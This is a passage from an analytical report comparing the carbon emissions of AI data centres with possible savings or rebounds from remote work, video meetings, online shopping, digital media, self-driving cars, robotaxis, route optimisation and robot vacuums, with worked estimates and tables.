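The IEA's 2 to 6 per cent is an estimate of what remote work could save, not a measurement of what these orders saved. World oil demand did weaken. Rogelberg reports that in April the IEA expected it to fall by 80,000 barrels a day in 2026, whereas in March it had forecast growth of 730,000. The revision is about 0.8 per cent of world consumption and covers every use of oil, including flights that airlines cancelled because of fuel costs. Ryan Kellogg, an energy economist at the University of Chicago, thought it too early to say whether people had changed their habits for good.

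American drivers barely reacted when petrol rose by more than 30 per cent, to an average of $4.10 a gallon in late March. They drove 0.8 per cent more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). Compared with the same months of 2025, driving fell by 0.7 per cent in May, which had one fewer working day, and rose by 0.9 per cent in June, which had one more.

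Transit ridership rose slightly. APTA estimated that it jumped by 12 per cent between February and March and suggested that petrol prices might push it up further. Later counts in APTA's *Public Transportation Ridership Report* (2026) show much smaller gains over the year before, of 3.5 per cent in the second quarter and 2.3 per cent in the first half, which implies growth of only about 1 per cent in the first quarter. Expensive petrol alone did not lead Americans to work from home, and office occupancy rose from 50 per cent of its pre-pandemic level in late 2025 to 54 per cent in early 2026.

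The pressure was also brief. Tankers began to move through the strait again in June, according to World Oil's *Hormuz reopens, but obstacles remain as oil markets seek path to normalcy* (2026), and oil was back at its pre-war price on 25 June, according to The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026). The trouble continued, and in August Iran was preparing conditions for reopening the strait, as Al-Monitor's *Oil prices fall after Iran steps up truce efforts* (2026) reported. But high prices lasted less than four months, which is too short a time for people to move house or sell a car, so the episode can show little about the long-run effects of remote work.

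### Remote work and data centres at world scale

The IEA's estimate makes it possible to compare remote work with data centres for the whole world. If 20 million barrels a day are 20 per cent of consumption, the world uses about 100 million. Road transport takes about 45 per cent of that, or 45 million barrels. Passenger cars use around 60 per cent of road energy in rich countries and less elsewhere, where lorries and scooters have a larger share, so half is a reasonable figure for the world. Burning a barrel of car fuel releases about 0.38 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world's cars therefore emit

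22.5 million × 0.38 × 365 = about 3,100 million tonnes a year

At 60 per cent instead of half, the total would be about 3,700 million tonnes. A cut of 2 to 6 per cent from the lower total saves 62 to 187 million tonnes a year. The table shows this saving divided by the data-centre emissions given earlier, so a value above 1 means remote work saves more than the data centres emit.

| Data centres | Emissions, million tonnes a year | With a 2 per cent cut | With a 6 per cent cut |
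|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, 2024 | 20.4 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| AI only, 2030 (projected) | 68.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| All types, recent estimate | 180 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| All types, 2035 (projected) | 350 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

On these figures, three more remote days for everyone who can take them would easily offset the emissions from running AI data centres in 2024, and might or might not offset those of 2030. They would offset the emissions of all data centres today only at the very top of the range. (Zheng and colleagues' 191.8 million tonnes, for a 10 per cent change in the United States alone, is more than the highest of these savings for the entire world, which is another reason to distrust it.)

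The top of the range is unlikely worldwide, because it requires every country to have long car commutes and many office jobs. If a quarter of drivers could work remotely and commuting makes up a fifth of car use, the saving is 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 3 per cent, which is about 94 million tonnes.

Several things would change that number, and most would lower it. In the English diaries, the people who worked at home most made other trips that cancelled about a third of the commuting they saved. A similar loss here would leave 63 million tonnes, slightly less than AI's projected emissions for 2030. Shen and colleagues cite research which found that American remote workers spend about a third of their remote hours in cafés, shared offices and similar places rather than at home, and that ignoring this understates emissions from commuting by 24 per cent. Heating homes during the day would reduce the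 saving further, by a little according to the Canadian calculations and possibly to nothing according to the English ones. Employers who gave up office space would increase it somewhat.

Remote work also offsets less of AI's emissions over time. A remote day saves no oil if the commuter drives an electric car, and it avoids fewer emissions as grids get cleaner. Cleaner grids also reduce data centres' emissions, but the AI projections in the table already account for some of that and still rise. Those projections also exclude the emissions from making chips and servers.

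A more serious problem for the comparison is that AI caused none of this remote work. A virus sent people home in 2020 and a war did so in 2026, and most of them needed only a laptop and a video link. If AI were responsible for one in ten of the extra remote days in the 3 per cent case, its share of the saving, after subtracting emissions from extra trips, would be about 6 million tonnes. That is less than a third of what AI data centres emitted in 2024. To offset its projected 2030 emissions through commuting alone, AI would have to cut the world's car emissions by 2.2 per cent, which is more than the low end of the reduction the IEA expects if everyone whose job permits it works three more days at home.

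AI may currently be reducing remote work. APTA cites surveys in which more than half of American employees said in early 2025 that they would resign rather than obey an order to return to the office. That share has since fallen to 7 per cent, which APTA attributes to a weaker job market and workers' fear that AI will replace them.

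## Video meetings and online shopping as substitutes for trips

In the Canadian data, a day without the commute avoids about 5.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. Replacing a return flight across the Atlantic with a video call avoids roughly two hundred times as much per passenger. Shopping trips are short, but people make them several times a week. Video meetings and online shopping both became common well before the current AI boom, so there is some evidence of how people responded to them.

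### A conference in person, online or both

Flights dominate the footprint of an international conference. In *Corporate travel reduced by a third on 2019 levels despite increased flying*, the campaign group Transport & Environment equates 6.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide with 48,000 flights from Paris to New York, or 144 tonnes per flight. If a plane carries 250 people, each passenger's share is 0.58 tonnes one way and 1.15 tonnes return. Someone who follows a three-day conference from home for eight hours a day uses about 24 gigabytes of data. At the 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte that Sepanta and colleagues assumed, and with a 50-watt laptop, that takes 2.6 kilowatt-hours and emits about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide.

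A hybrid conference, with some people in the room and others online, can avoid almost none or almost all of the emissions from travel. Suppose 200 people come to a conference in Paris by train from nearby, emitting 20 kilograms each, and 100 fly from New York.

| Who joins online | People online | Emissions, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 119 |
| Everyone who would have come by train | 200 | 115 |
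| Half of each group | 150 | 60 |
| Everyone who would have flown | 100 | 4 |
| Everyone | 300 | 0.3 |

Keeping the 200 train passengers at home saves 3 per cent, while keeping the 100 New Yorkers at home saves 97 per cent. The share of people attending online is therefore a poor guide to the saving. (The table leaves out hotels, the venue and the warming caused by aircraft contrails, most of which would count against meeting in person.)

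Measured results for ordinary work meetings in Sweden are more modest. In 2011 the Swedish government began a project to promote virtual meetings in 19 public agencies. *When the impossible becomes possible* (Winslott Hiselius and Arnfalk, 2021) reports that business travel emissions per employee fell by 25 per cent in these agencies over seven years, compared with 6 per cent in other Swedish authorities. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, the project cut emissions by about 20 per cent. The effect was smaller if the 19 agencies started with more travel that virtual meetings could replace.

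The decline then levelled off. Shortly before the pandemic, 45 per cent of the agencies' business travellers thought virtual meetings could not replace any of their trips, and only 15 per cent thought they could replace more than half. Forecasters had been more optimistic. The Climate Group, a non-profit organisation, had estimated that videoconferencing could replace about 30 per cent of business travel by 2020, and another forecast put the share at 25 to 65 per cent by 2030.

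### Business flying since 2020

In 2020 nearly everyone had to try video meetings. Bill Gates predicted that more than half of business travel would disappear, according to Fortune (2023). The Atlanta Fed's *Businesses Anticipate Slashing Postpandemic Travel Budgets* (2020) reported that American firms also expected large, lasting cuts in their travel budgets and a shift to virtual meetings.

The lasting fall has been much smaller than Gates predicted. Stone's *Losing altitude* reports that business flights to and from the UK in 2023 were 29 per cent below their 2019 level, and Delta Air Lines said late that year that its business travel was down about 20 per cent. Northstar Meetings Group's *GBTA Projects Slower Business Travel Growth in 2025-'26* (2025) reports that world spending on business travel was heading for a record in 2025, but was still 14 per cent below its pre-pandemic level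 after inflation. The industry's trade association, GBTA (2026), forecasts 1.84 billion business trips in 2026, 1.3 per cent more than in 2025. If spending after inflation is a fair guide to the number of trips, people are still making roughly an eighth fewer business trips than before the pandemic.

The shortfall is larger when compared with where business travel would have been without the pandemic. Business travel is now about 23 per cent below the level it would have reached if it had grown by 2 per cent a year. Video calls are only one possible reason, along with higher fares, tighter budgets and trade disputes.

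UK residents made 94.6 million trips abroad in 2024, 1.6 per cent more than in 2019, according to The Independent, so a general reluctance to fly does not explain the fall in business travel. Large events have nearly recovered. Travel Tomorrow's *Business travel market value predicted to smash 2.1 trillion* puts hotel group bookings for events at 97 per cent of their 2019 level in late 2025. Companies seem to have cut smaller meetings more than conferences.

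They also seem to have cut short flights more than long ones. Aviation Week's *How Airlines Are Coping With Business Travel Shifts* cites a survey comparing flights per person in 2022 with 2019. Short-haul flights were down 31 per cent for business and 4 per cent for leisure. The gap was smaller for long-haul flights, which were down 19 per cent for business and 14 per cent for leisure. Some borders were still closed in 2022, which makes the long-haul figures harder to interpret. But if long trips are harder to replace, the number of trips avoided will overstate the fuel saved.

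Large companies report bigger cuts. Transport & Environment found that business travel emissions at 239 companies fell by 34 per cent between 2019 and 2023. They fell by 48 per cent at companies with a target for air travel, and by 28 per cent at those with no target covering business travel. The group credits the targets for the difference, and they may well help, but companies that already intend to fly less are also more likely to set one. The 28 per cent figure is a better guide to what happened without a deliberate climate policy, although it also includes savings from tighter budgets and more efficient aircraft.

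Emissions from business travel rose by 41 per cent at the bank JPMorgan Chase and fell by 67 per cent at the insurer Swiss Re, although both could hold as many video calls as they liked. Access to video software therefore cannot explain why companies differ so much, which fits Mokhtarian's point about social and institutional barriers.

Ipsos' *Business Travel Survey 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,000 British travel decision-makers. Remote working had replaced some business travel at 48 per cent of firms, most or all of it at 19 per cent, and none at 33 per cent. Ipsos interviewed only firms that had travelled in the past year, so the survey missed any that had stopped. Yet the share of employees making domestic business trips had fallen only from 37 per cent before the pandemic to 34 per cent in 2024, after a low of 31 per cent in autumn 2021. Flying also rose from 10 to 14 per cent of domestic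 business trips, so emissions from these trips may not have fallen.

One question in the survey roughly indicates how readily firms would replace a flight today. Ipsos asked companies that use night flights what they would do if there were none. Some 74 per cent said they would take a daytime flight, and 12 per cent said they would use video or another form of remote working. Firms have probably already replaced the trips that were easiest to give up.

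Business flights still emit enough to matter beside AI computing. Transport & Environment lists 25 companies, including Google, that fly a lot and have no target for reducing it. Their flights emit 6.9 million tonnes a year, about a third of what Xie and colleagues estimated for all AI data centres in 2024. Cutting these emissions by 34 per cent would save 2.3 million tonnes a year.

### Whether video calls lead to more trips

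Video calls can also lead to more trips, because easier contact widens people's networks. Mokhtarian argued that this effect, called complementarity, usually appears more slowly than substitution, so a study of one year's cancelled flights would miss most of it.

If everyone joined the Paris conference online, 100 people would avoid a transatlantic return flight. Suppose 1,000 others who could never have afforded the trip also took part. Their video streams would emit about a tonne in total, less than one return flight. But complementarity would cancel the whole saving if one in ten of them later took a return flight across the Atlantic to see someone they had met online.

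There is little direct evidence on how often online contacts lead to new trips. Total business travel is still below its 2019 level after six years of routine video calls, which suggests that the calls have so far replaced at least as many trips as they have generated. This comparison is not conclusive, because higher fares may be holding back trips that new contacts would otherwise have produced, and some working relationships that began online are only a few years old and may still lead to travel.

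Remote work may also shift flying from business to leisure. Ed Bastian, Delta's chief executive, told Fortune that he was not worried about the lost business trips, because people who can work from anywhere were taking working holidays instead. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, if an employee skips a meeting in London and later flies to Lisbon to work for a fortnight, a count of business trips would show a saving and miss the Lisbon flight.

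AI is now generating some business travel. WiT's *Global business travel spending to hit record $1.71 trillion in 2026* (2026) reports that GBTA sees investment in AI and related technology as a significant driver of business travel, particularly in North America and Asia Pacific. Companies send people to build data centres, install software and meet customers. These trips result from the industry's growth rather than from easier contact, and an inventory of data-centre emissions does not include them.

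### When a delivery van replaces a car trip

Online shopping saves the most when one van serves many people who would otherwise each drive to a shop. A shopper who drives five kilometres each way emits 2 kilograms at the Canadian average for cars. A van that emits 0.25 kilograms per kilometre and drives 80 kilometres a day emits 20 kilograms. If it makes 100 deliveries, each accounts for 0.2 kilograms, a tenth of the car trip's emissions.

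The result depends on drop density, the number of deliveries a van makes for the distance it covers. Next-day delivery tends to lower drop density because the van has to leave before more orders can come in from the same street. If it makes only 25 deliveries over the same distance, each accounts for 0.8 kilograms of emissions. Failed deliveries have a similar effect. If 20 of 100 customers are out, the van makes 80 deliveries at 0.25 kilograms each and has to return later with the other 20 parcels.

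What the shopper does with the car usually matters more:

| How someone buys the goods | Emissions, kilograms | Compared with driving to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Drives to the shop | 2.0 | |
| Orders online, van makes 100 deliveries | 0.2 | −90 per cent |
| Orders online, van makes 25 deliveries | 0.8 | −60 per cent |
| Drives to a shop to look, then orders online | 2.2 | +10 per cent |
| Does the same, gets three separate parcels, then drives to return one | 4.6 | +130 per cent |

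These invented examples come close to the range in the research. *Evidence Synthesis of Indirect Impacts of Digitalisation on Energy and Emissions* (Wilson, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates from a review of 21 studies, in which the effect of online shopping on a purchase's carbon footprint ranges from a 94 per cent cut to a 140 per cent increase. The footprint falls most when shoppers make far fewer car trips and an efficient network combines their deliveries. It rises most when they still drive to browse or return goods, or split one purchase into several.

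Online shopping can save carbon even if only some deliveries replace a car trip. In this example, when a van makes 100 deliveries, ten of them emit as much as one car trip, so online shopping breaks even if one delivery in ten replaces a car trip. With 25 deliveries per van, four in ten must replace one. Ordering online saves little or no carbon if the shopper would have walked to the shop or stopped there on the way home from work.

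People still make many shopping trips despite the growth of online shopping. Wilson and colleagues note that the average American consumer makes more than 300 trips to shops a year. In Britain, online sales make up 27.6 per cent of retail sales, yet people in England made only 8 per cent fewer shopping trips in 2024 than in 2019. The two British figures are not directly comparable, because the online share includes growth from before 2019.

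Counting emissions per purchase also leaves out any increase in the number of purchases. Online shopping is easier and quicker, and Wilson and colleagues expect it to encourage impulse buying. Suppose making a product emits 10 kilograms. Replacing the car trip with a full van saves 1.8 kilograms per purchase, but each extra purchase adds 10.2. About 18 extra purchases for every 100 would cancel the saving, even if vans replaced every car trip.

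Faster delivery may encourage people to buy more. Amanta and colleagues interviewed 14 British households about next-day shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and streaming. They found that people who were used to instant films and music had come to expect similar speed and convenience from shops. The sample is too small to establish how common this expectation is, or how much more people buy because of it.

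Most of the 21 studies left out changes in shoppers' behaviour and newer services such as very fast delivery and orders from abroad. Orders from abroad could matter a good deal because some travel by air. Transport & Environment cites an analysis in which emissions from freight aircraft rose by 40 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while those from passenger aircraft fell by 3 per cent. Online orders probably explain part of the rise, though freight planes carry many other goods.

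Total delivery emissions can be comparable to those of AI computing. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate of 13.7 million tonnes for online shopping in China in 2018, two thirds of what AI data centres worldwide emitted in 2024. Better routing could reduce delivery emissions by fitting more deliveries into the same distance, but it would not cut emissions from the trips shoppers still make by car.

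### E-books, streamed music and film

Some products can now be delivered electronically instead of by van. *Digitalisation of goods* (Court and Sorrell, 2020) reviewed 31 studies of the energy used by electronic substitutes for material products, including books, newspapers, music and video.

CREDS (2023), a British research programme on energy demand, uses e-books to explain what such a study should count. Making, running and disposing of the e-reader all take energy, as do the data centres and networks that deliver the book. The saving comes from not printing and transporting a paper book. If making an e-reader emits 30 kilograms and a paper book 1 kilogram, the device has to replace 30 paper books before it saves any emissions. Someone who buys ten books a year and gets a new device after two years would reach only 20. Borrowing paper books from a library would lower the emissions of the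 paper option further.

Wilson and colleagues give a range of effects for digital substitutes, from a 90 per cent cut in energy use to a doubling. They cite Court and Sorrell's review, which found that studies overestimate savings when they leave out induced demand. Amanta and colleagues, citing the same review, warn that a digital product does not necessarily use less energy than what it replaces, and that the estimated saving depends heavily on what researchers assume about users.

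Streaming shows why rebound could be large here. A subscriber pays nothing extra to watch another film. Suppose a streamed film uses 90 per cent less energy than a DVD. Someone who used to buy one DVD a month and now streams three films a week, or about thirteen a month, uses 30 per cent more energy than before. Not all of that increase is rebound if she used to watch broadcast television on other evenings, because streaming replaced that as well as the DVD.

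### How study design changes the result

Amanta and colleagues summarise a wider set of 150 studies on more than 25 digital applications and conclude that most could either help or harm the climate. They cite a 2024 paper by Wilson and colleagues for this, which covers seven applications in transport, three in consumer goods and a group of four in industry. For transport and consumer goods, Wilson and colleagues converted each estimate into a percentage change from a situation without the technology and reported the most extreme results in each direction.

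| Application | Most favourable estimate | Least favourable estimate | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing shared by several passengers | −55 per cent | −18 per cent | Distance driven |
| Ordinary ride-hailing | +41 per cent | +90 per cent | Energy use |
| Apps combining public and shared transport | −50 per cent | +20 per cent | Energy use |
| Trading or renting goods between individuals | −89 per cent | +55 per cent | Carbon emissions |

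Ordinary and shared ride-hailing are unusual because all the estimates for each agree on the direction of the effect. But the estimates for ordinary ride-hailing come mostly from observing real services in American cities, while those for shared rides come from simulations. Wilson and colleagues point out that favourable results often assume a well-planned system, with shared cars feeding into public transport, whereas competing companies may take passengers from buses and drive empty cars to pick them up. Shared rides might look worse if more people used them and researchers could measure the results.

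The ranges do not show what is typical, and averaging their ends would be meaningless. A large percentage reduction may also save few tonnes of emissions. For example, halving the energy used by DVDs saves little if people hardly buy them. Wilson and colleagues found much smaller effects across whole industries, where a 1 per cent increase in digital technology was associated with changes in energy use ranging from a 0.58 per cent fall to a 0.04 per cent rise. They conclude that digital technology will not transform energy use on its own. ClimateXChange's *Digital connectivity and climate change in Scotland*, another review, also found mixed evidence that better connectivity reduces emissions.

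Studies disagree partly because researchers design them differently. Wilson and colleagues criticise studies led by the technology industry for reporting only savings. They cite a global assessment by the Global e-Sustainability Initiative, an industry body, in which every digital technology reduced emissions.

Coroama, Dumbrava and Wilson (2025), whose work Amanta and colleagues summarise, tested this more formally using more than 100 estimates from 60 studies of eight digital applications in finance and retail. They scored each estimate on 11 features of the underlying study, such as sample size, method and which effects it counted, and checked whether estimates with a given feature differed from the rest. Six of the features made a statistically significant difference. Benefits were significantly smaller in studies that counted indirect effects, rebound or induced demand, in studies by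 independent organisations, and in studies whose results were more likely to apply elsewhere.

The rebound result follows partly from arithmetic, because counting extra purchases in a study of avoided car trips can only reduce the saving. It still supports Mokhtarian's argument about narrow studies, as Hook and colleagues' review of remote work did.

The finding about independent organisations is harder to interpret. A company that sells delivery software has a reason to publish favourable results, but it may also have good data on its own vans and none on how its customers use their cars. Independent researchers may find smaller benefits because they count rebound more often, in which case the two findings overlap and adding them would count the same effect twice. They may also study different applications. If a company and an independent team each analysed the same deliveries, with and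 without rebound, the results would help to separate these explanations.

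## Trials of automated driving, delivery routing and household robots

Another way to measure rebound is to give people an automated service and record what they do with it. Software can now drive a car, plan a delivery round or steer a vacuum cleaner. These jobs used to take someone's time, which limited how much driving or cleaning got done. Automated driving makes journeys easier, so it could undo some of the saving from journeys avoided through remote work.

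### A chauffeur in place of a self-driving car

Households could not buy a fully self-driving car in 2019, so researchers in California hired professional drivers to imitate one. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Nine households had the service for two weeks and the rest for one. The chauffeur drove one of the household's own cars and could take it out alone, for example to collect a takeaway. The households still paid for fuel, parking and tolls, so the service mainly removed the effort of driving.

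GPS devices tracked every car in the household, and a phone app recorded most of the adults' other trips. Harb and colleagues compared the chauffeur weeks with ordinary weeks before and after.

| Change in chauffeur weeks | All trips | Leaving out trips with only the chauffeur aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | +60 per cent | +33 per cent |
| Number of trips, by any means of travel | +25 per cent | +3 per cent |
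| Trips of 20 miles or more | +75 per cent | +50 per cent |

People made only 3 per cent more trips themselves, which is not a statistically significant increase, but they went farther and switched to the car from other kinds of transport. Public transport trips fell by 71 per cent, ride-hailing by 58 per cent and cycling by 37 per cent. Trips with only the chauffeur aboard made up 47.5 per cent of the added miles. The abstract's figure of "over half" also includes trips on which the chauffeur carried only children or friends.

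Pick-ups and returns home accounted for 78 per cent of the empty miles. Some participants sent the car home from the office because parking in central Sacramento was expensive. If a commuter who lives ten miles from work does this, the car covers 40 miles a day instead of 20. Even if she works at home two days a week, it covers 120 miles a week, more than the 100 she would drive by commuting normally for five days.

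Driving rose by 18 per cent in families with children and by 121 per cent among elderly participants. One household, with an elderly member and another whose disability prevented driving, increased its vehicle miles by 700 per cent. The disabled member had relied on public transport for an hour-long commute, which the chauffeur cut in half. Much of the extra driving was clearly worthwhile, but it still used fuel.

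By the break-even formula given earlier, a car would need to use 37.5 per cent less energy per mile to offset a 60 per cent rise in distance driven. Smoother braking and acceleration are unlikely to save that much. Switching from petrol to electricity could, but it would save just as much per mile with a human driver.

The 60 per cent increase may be too high. The service was a novelty, and 34 per cent of participants said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week. Harb and colleagues found no significant difference in distance travelled between the weeks before and after, but that comparison would miss trips moved equally from both. The ordinary weeks also resembled a week that the same households had recorded for a 2018 survey, which is better evidence against a large shift. Without trips that started or ended outside the region, the increase drops to 44 per cent. Six of the nine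 households that had a second chauffeur week drove less in it than in the first, although a single long trip often explained the change.

Other features of the experiment probably reduced driving. About 70 per cent of participants said they would have used a real self-driving car more. One cancelled a late-night trip because they wanted the driver early the next morning, whereas a self-driving car could have made both trips. The 60-hour limit also ruled out some last-minute errands.

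An earlier pilot with 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area also found that the chauffeured car's mileage rose, by 82 per cent compared with 114 per cent in Sacramento. But the Sacramento households were not typical. Harb and colleagues invited 862 households, and in the 43 that took part, 88 per cent of people had a degree and two thirds of respondents were eager for self-driving cars. The evidence that mileage rises is fairly convincing, but the size of the increase is best treated as the first reaction of enthusiasts.

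### Robotaxis with nobody aboard

Robotaxis provide evidence from real driverless cars, although passengers pay by the ride instead of owning the car. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports its mileage to California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. The fleet drove 33.3 million miles, 18 per cent more than in the previous quarter, so more than four fifths of the added miles were empty. The number of rides fell by 3 per cent.

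Some of this may be temporary. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than customers, was preparing to serve new areas, or had spread its cars less efficiently after a pause in freeway driving. But in a study by Awad Abdelhalim, described in *Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026), robotaxis were already driving about 45 per cent of their miles without passengers, much like ordinary taxis and ride-hailing cars. The robotaxis' average wait between passengers had fallen from 28 minutes to 18, probably because a bigger fleet is easier to spread around a city.

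Abdelhalim attributes the high share to robotaxis setting out from a depot, whereas ride-hailing drivers start from homes scattered across the area. Electric robotaxis also have to return to charge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) found that, including those journeys, Waymo's cars spent 44 per cent of their driving time without passengers in late 2025.

A taxi that is empty for 45 per cent of its miles drives 1.8 miles for every mile it carries someone. If the passenger would otherwise have driven her own car, the ride adds 82 per cent to the distance driven. If she would have taken an ordinary taxi, it adds almost nothing, and if she would have walked or caught a bus, all the driving is extra. The mileage figures do not record how passengers would otherwise have travelled, so they cannot show whether robotaxis have increased driving overall. The estimates given earlier for ordinary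 ride-hailing all show a rise in energy use.

Emissions depend on the fuel as well as the distance. The table uses the average Waymo ride of 4.25 miles, the third-quarter share of empty miles, and the earlier figures for petrol cars, electric cars and US electricity.

| How someone travels 4.25 miles | Kilograms of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| On foot, or on a bus that runs anyway | about 0 |
| Drives an electric car | 0.5 |
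| Takes an electric robotaxi | 1.0 |
| Drives a petrol car | 1.4 |
| Takes a petrol taxi with as many empty miles | 2.6 |

An electric robotaxi emits less than a private petrol car but about twice as much as a private electric car. The robotaxi figure excludes the power for its sensors and computers, and any remote support. At these rates, Waymo's Californian fleet emits about 16,500 tonnes a year, less than a thousandth of what AI data centres emitted in 2024.

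Automated driving remains largely untested on long commutes, where easier driving could add the most distance. Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, and paused all freeway driving in November 2026 after a Californian ban (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### Delivery routes and the price of freight

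Routing software saves fuel by choosing a better order for a driver's stops. Ten stops can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and a hundred in far too many for any computer to check. The software usually starts with a reasonable route, tries many small changes, and keeps those that shorten it.

Suppose a van has four deliveries along one road, at 2, 10, 4 and 8 kilometres from the depot. Making them in that order and returning to the depot means driving 28 kilometres. Making them in order of distance means driving 20, a saving of 29 per cent. Few experienced drivers would choose the first route, so real savings are smaller. The American parcel company UPS uses a routing system called ORION, for which He and colleagues cite savings of 8 to 10 per cent.

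That range depends on the routes used for comparison. If drivers already took shortcuts that weren't in the old plan, comparing ORION with that plan would overstate what it saved. Promised delivery deadlines also limit how much any program can rearrange the stops.

Some of the saving could be lost if people send more freight once it gets cheaper. He and colleagues use a long-run rebound of about 32 per cent for road transport. Applied to ORION's savings, that rebound would leave a net cut of 5.4 to 6.8 per cent, with deliveries growing by about 3 or 4 per cent. But they note that some of their transport evidence covers personal travel, and that nobody has yet estimated the rebound from AI in this sector.

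A rebound figure for better fuel economy may also be wrong for routing software, which saves drivers' hours as well as fuel. The example below assumes that fuel makes up 25 per cent of the cost of moving freight by lorry, the driver 40 per cent and everything else 35 per cent. It also assumes that competition passes every saving on to customers, who send 1 per cent more freight for each 1 per cent fall in price. Each change below cuts the fuel needed per delivery by 10 per cent.

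| Change | Fall in price | Growth in freight | Change in fuel use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient engine | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent | −8 per cent |
| Better route, which also saves 10 per cent of the driver's time | 6.5 per cent | 6.5 per cent | −4 per cent |
| Better route and no driver | 42.5 per cent | 42.5 per cent | +28 per cent |

These numbers are invented, and customers may respond much less where transport is a small part of a product's price. Carriers might also keep some of the saving as profit. Still, people have a much stronger reason to ship more when automation removes wage costs than when it only shortens a route, so the same fuel saving can lead to very different total fuel use.

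Faster freight can increase driving even if the volume of goods stays the same. A shop that used to receive one full lorry a week may switch to two half-full ones to keep less stock. This doubles the distance driven, so total fuel use rises even though a half-full lorry uses somewhat less fuel per mile.

### Robot vacuums in ten homes

Household robots are simpler to test, since researchers can measure both the electricity a robot uses and the time it saves. Vrain, Bieser and Wilson lent robot vacuum cleaners to ten households in and around Oxford, none of which had owned one before (*How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*). The households kept a diary of their floor cleaning for 30 days, then had the robot for the next 30. The researchers interviewed them again 15 to 18 months later.

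| | Before | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| People's cleaning time, minutes a week | 52 | about 29 (−45 per cent) |
| Total cleaning time, including the robot's | 52 | about 150 (+189 per cent) |
| Electricity, kilowatt-hours a week | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The robot cut people's cleaning time by about 24 minutes a week but ran for around two hours. Once cleaning took little of their own time, people had much more of it done, just as the Sacramento households sent their cars on trips they would not have driven themselves.

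Wilson, Amanta and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Impacts of Digitalised Daily Life on Climate Change* that energy use rose on average during the trial. The averages in the later journal article show almost no change, with increases in five of the ten households. The robot drew less power than an ordinary vacuum cleaner, so electricity per minute of cleaning fell by about two thirds, but the extra minutes used up nearly all of that saving, a rebound of about 96 per cent. The minutes are not directly comparable, because the original 52 included sweeping and mopping by hand, and a small robot cleans less floor per minute than a full-size vacuum.

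The extra cleaning is direct rebound, but there may also have been time rebound. While the robot ran, most participants did other chores, cooked, worked, read or watched television. One washed the skirting boards because the clean floor made everything else look dirty. Few seem to have travelled more, but participants did not keep full-day diaries, so Vrain and colleagues could not measure this properly. Extra travel could easily matter more than the robot's electricity use, because driving a petrol car half a mile emits about as much as generating the electricity for a week's vacuuming, at the US average used earlier.

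A trial of ten households is too small to show much about energy use. Use rose in five of them, which is the average result to expect from chance alone. Smart-plug data were incomplete for six vacuum cleaners in the first phase, so Vrain and colleagues estimated some of the baseline from the machines' rated power and the diaries. The households also came from a group that had volunteered to try digital technology, and one participant admitted to making more effort during the trial.

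Some of the effect had worn off by the follow-up, when total cleaning time was 44 per cent above its original level and at least three households had stopped using their robots. These results are based on what people remembered of the previous seven days.

Yamagami and Mizobuchi's *Studies on Substitution between Time and Energy in Household Sector* describes a larger Japanese experiment with a control group. Fifty randomly chosen households received robot vacuums, and a month later they were using about 5 per cent less electricity than the 250 households in the control group. Richer households appeared to save less electricity, perhaps because they spent the time they saved on leisure or study.

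A 5 per cent saving is surprisingly large. For a home that uses 300 kilowatt-hours a month, it would be 15 kilowatt-hours, about nine times what the Oxford households used for vacuuming. Most of it would have to come from changes in other activities, or from chance. The result was also provisional, and according to Vrain and colleagues, the version published in 2024 found that households with robots increased their energy consumption. Because the two accounts conflict, neither the saving nor the increase can be relied on.

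In a separate survey with 646 usable responses, Yamagami and Mizobuchi found that the time rebound from dishwashers and online food shopping raised household energy use by about 2.6 per cent. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, which ran the project behind the ten-household trial, calls rebound effects widespread. They may be widespread in people's behaviour, but there is much less evidence that they raise a household's total energy use.

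### From one household to all of them

The Japanese experiment is the best designed of these for showing cause because it used random assignment, although its result is unsettled. The Sacramento and Oxford trials compared each household with itself, which removes lasting differences such as income or home size, but not the effect of knowing that the trial will soon end. The Oxford researchers held a prize draw in which five households won a robot. The five losing households could have served as an unplanned control group, but four of them bought a robot anyway. Robotaxi records cover millions of rides but have no comparison group. A lottery for a year of free rides would show much more about how driverless cars change travel.

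Even a perfect trial would not show whether remote work can offset the extra driving, because that depends on how many people get self-driving cars and how many work from home. If ten households that each drive 200 miles a week got self-driving cars and drove 60% more, as in Sacramento, they would add 1,200 miles a week between them. A hybrid worker who commutes ten miles each way saves 40 miles a week by staying at home two days, so it would take 30 such workers to offset the increase.

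If a tenth of all American driving grew by 60 per cent, cars would cover about 200 billion more miles a year. At the figures used here, that would emit 64 million tonnes of carbon dioxide with petrol cars, close to the 68.7 million projected for AI data centres worldwide in 2030, or 25 million with electric ones. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because 43 scattered households are too few to congest a road. Millions of self-driving cars would slow traffic, and some people would drive less as a result. If the earlier estimate for congested roads also applies in reverse, other drivers would eventually give up half as many miles as the new cars added.

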